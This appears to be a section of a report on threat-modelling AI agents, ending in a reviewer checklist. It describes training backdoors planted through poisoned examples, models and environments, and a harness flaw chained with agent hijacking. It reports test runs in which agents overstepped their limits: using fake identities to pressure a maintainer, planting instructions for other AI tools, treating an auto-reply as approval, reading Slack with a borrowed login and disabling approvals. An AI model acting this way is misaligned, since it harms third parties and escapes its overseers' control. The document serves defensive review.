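A company can normally vet, replace or sue a supplier, but it has no relationship with whoever wrote a page that the clerk's agent finds by search. Jiang and colleagues include such pages in the data supply chain, although the usual supply-chain practices don't help with them. There is no publisher to approve, and a signature would prove only that a stranger wrote the page, so the company has to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

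The framework also assumes that the user is honest. A dishonest clerk could tell her agent to pay an accomplice, and every page, file and tool involved would be genuine. Barclay notes that some agents let users send them prompts remotely, so someone who took over her account could do the same.

The model might refuse to help with fraud. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But that is the developer's own claim, and a request to pay an accomplice's invoice may look ordinary. A better control is to have a second person release large payments, as finance departments did long before they had agents.

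### Backdoors from training

Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the model's weights. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied attackers who can influence training. These attackers try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent encounters a particular trigger:

- if the trigger is in what the agent observes, it follows the attacker's policy;
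- otherwise, it follows its normal policy.

In most of the tests, the attacker's policy was to send the user's private data to a remote server. The researchers planted it in three ways:

- **Poisoned examples.** The attacker supplies some of the recorded sessions that a developer uses for training. On tool-calling tasks, 100 poisoned examples in a set of about 4,000 produced a 97% attack success rate, whereas 40 had no effect.
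- **A poisoned model.** The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on tool-calling tasks and every time on web tasks.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker plants an injection where a "teacher" agent will encounter it while recording sessions for training. A second model learns from those sessions. It then followed the same injection in 100% of tool-calling tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41%.

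The poisoned environment makes the framework's boundary less clear. The attacker changes only what an agent finds in its surroundings, as the Man-in-the-Environment adversary does, but the effect ends up in another model's weights, where it would remain even if the malicious page were deleted.

Performance tests wouldn't reveal these backdoors either, because the poisoned models generally completed users' tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones. A detector that examines changes in a model's weights caught every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

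Boisvert and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the rates they found may not apply to the clerk's commercial agent. Her company can't inspect how a large developer trained its model and should record that it relies on the developer for this. The risk would be more immediate if the company trained a model on records of the clerk's sessions, because the model could learn from a malicious invoice in those records to follow the instructions in the next one.

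### Flaws in the harness

The harness can also fail without any change to the model or its sources. The Plugin4Shell flaw, for example, let attackers replace plugins that companies had pinned. A harness flaw can make an injection much more damaging.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

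A company that kept software flaws and injections in separate threat models might have rated both minor. The clerk's inventory should therefore list the harness itself, with its version and who can update it.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority simply because doing so helps it finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on cybersecurity challenges in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

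In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. It also tried to plant instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read them. The agent was acting as a Man-in-the-Environment adversary towards others, although no outsider had attacked it.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters for cyberattacks, and Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The mistake doesn't fully explain the outcome, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information they needed.

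In September, AISI published results from simulations of the same kind of behaviour, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated the automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. AISI's main caveat is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

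A finance clerk's agent has a different job, and tests on more ordinary work give lower rates. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, or about six per 10,000 tasks for Astra. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in OpenAI's. Both results can be right, since a hard hacking challenge can prompt behavior that routine programming doesn't.

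Another AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed cases.

Some of the actions flagged in OpenAI's simulation would be serious in a finance department. In one case, Astra used a service's login to read Slack messages. In another, it turned off approval for individual actions before scheduling an automated task. The clerk's agent might use a colleague's saved login to supply a missing approval so that the batch is ready by Friday. The company would find no malicious source in its inventory. The agent's own narrow login would limit the damage here too, as long as the agent couldn't reach other logins.

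### Questions for accepting or returning a threat model

A reviewer can accept a threat model that leaves some risks open if it records who accepted each risk and why. The reviewer should send back a threat model that fails any of the checks below. The question about incidents is based on three questions that Abutbul proposes.

| Question | Return the threat model if |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker change, and what can't they? | It describes a "supply-chain attacker" without stating whether they can write to the computer |
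| Who can write to each input, directly or through the agent? | It treats the agent's notes as trusted because the agent wrote them |
| How does it cover sources that nobody can list in advance? | Its only control for web pages or strangers' emails is to vet suppliers |
| What if an input is false but contains no instructions? | Every attack through data is a prompt injection |
| What is the most harmful call to each tool that the harness would accept? | The analysis stops at the tool's publisher and code |
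| What lasts beyond a session, and which outputs return as inputs? | The clean-up plan removes the original email or file but not the notes and records based on it |
| What if the harness fails, or an attacker compromises a toolmaker's release process? | It assumes that every safeguard and update works as documented |
| Where did the model and any extra training data come from? | The company trains on recorded sessions without checking what outsiders put in them |
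| What if the user is dishonest, or the agent oversteps by itself? | Every harm in the document starts with an outside attacker |
| Which model, harness, safeguards and attacker does each success rate describe? | A rate from another system appears as the probability for this one |
| Which controls still work if the model does what the attacker wants? | All the main controls depend on the model, or on one person approving a long list |
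| After an incident, could the company establish what prompted the action, whose authority the agent used and what changed? | The company keeps only file records, or only the agent's own account |
| Which changes reopen the review? | A new model, tool, login or shared memory can go into use without one |
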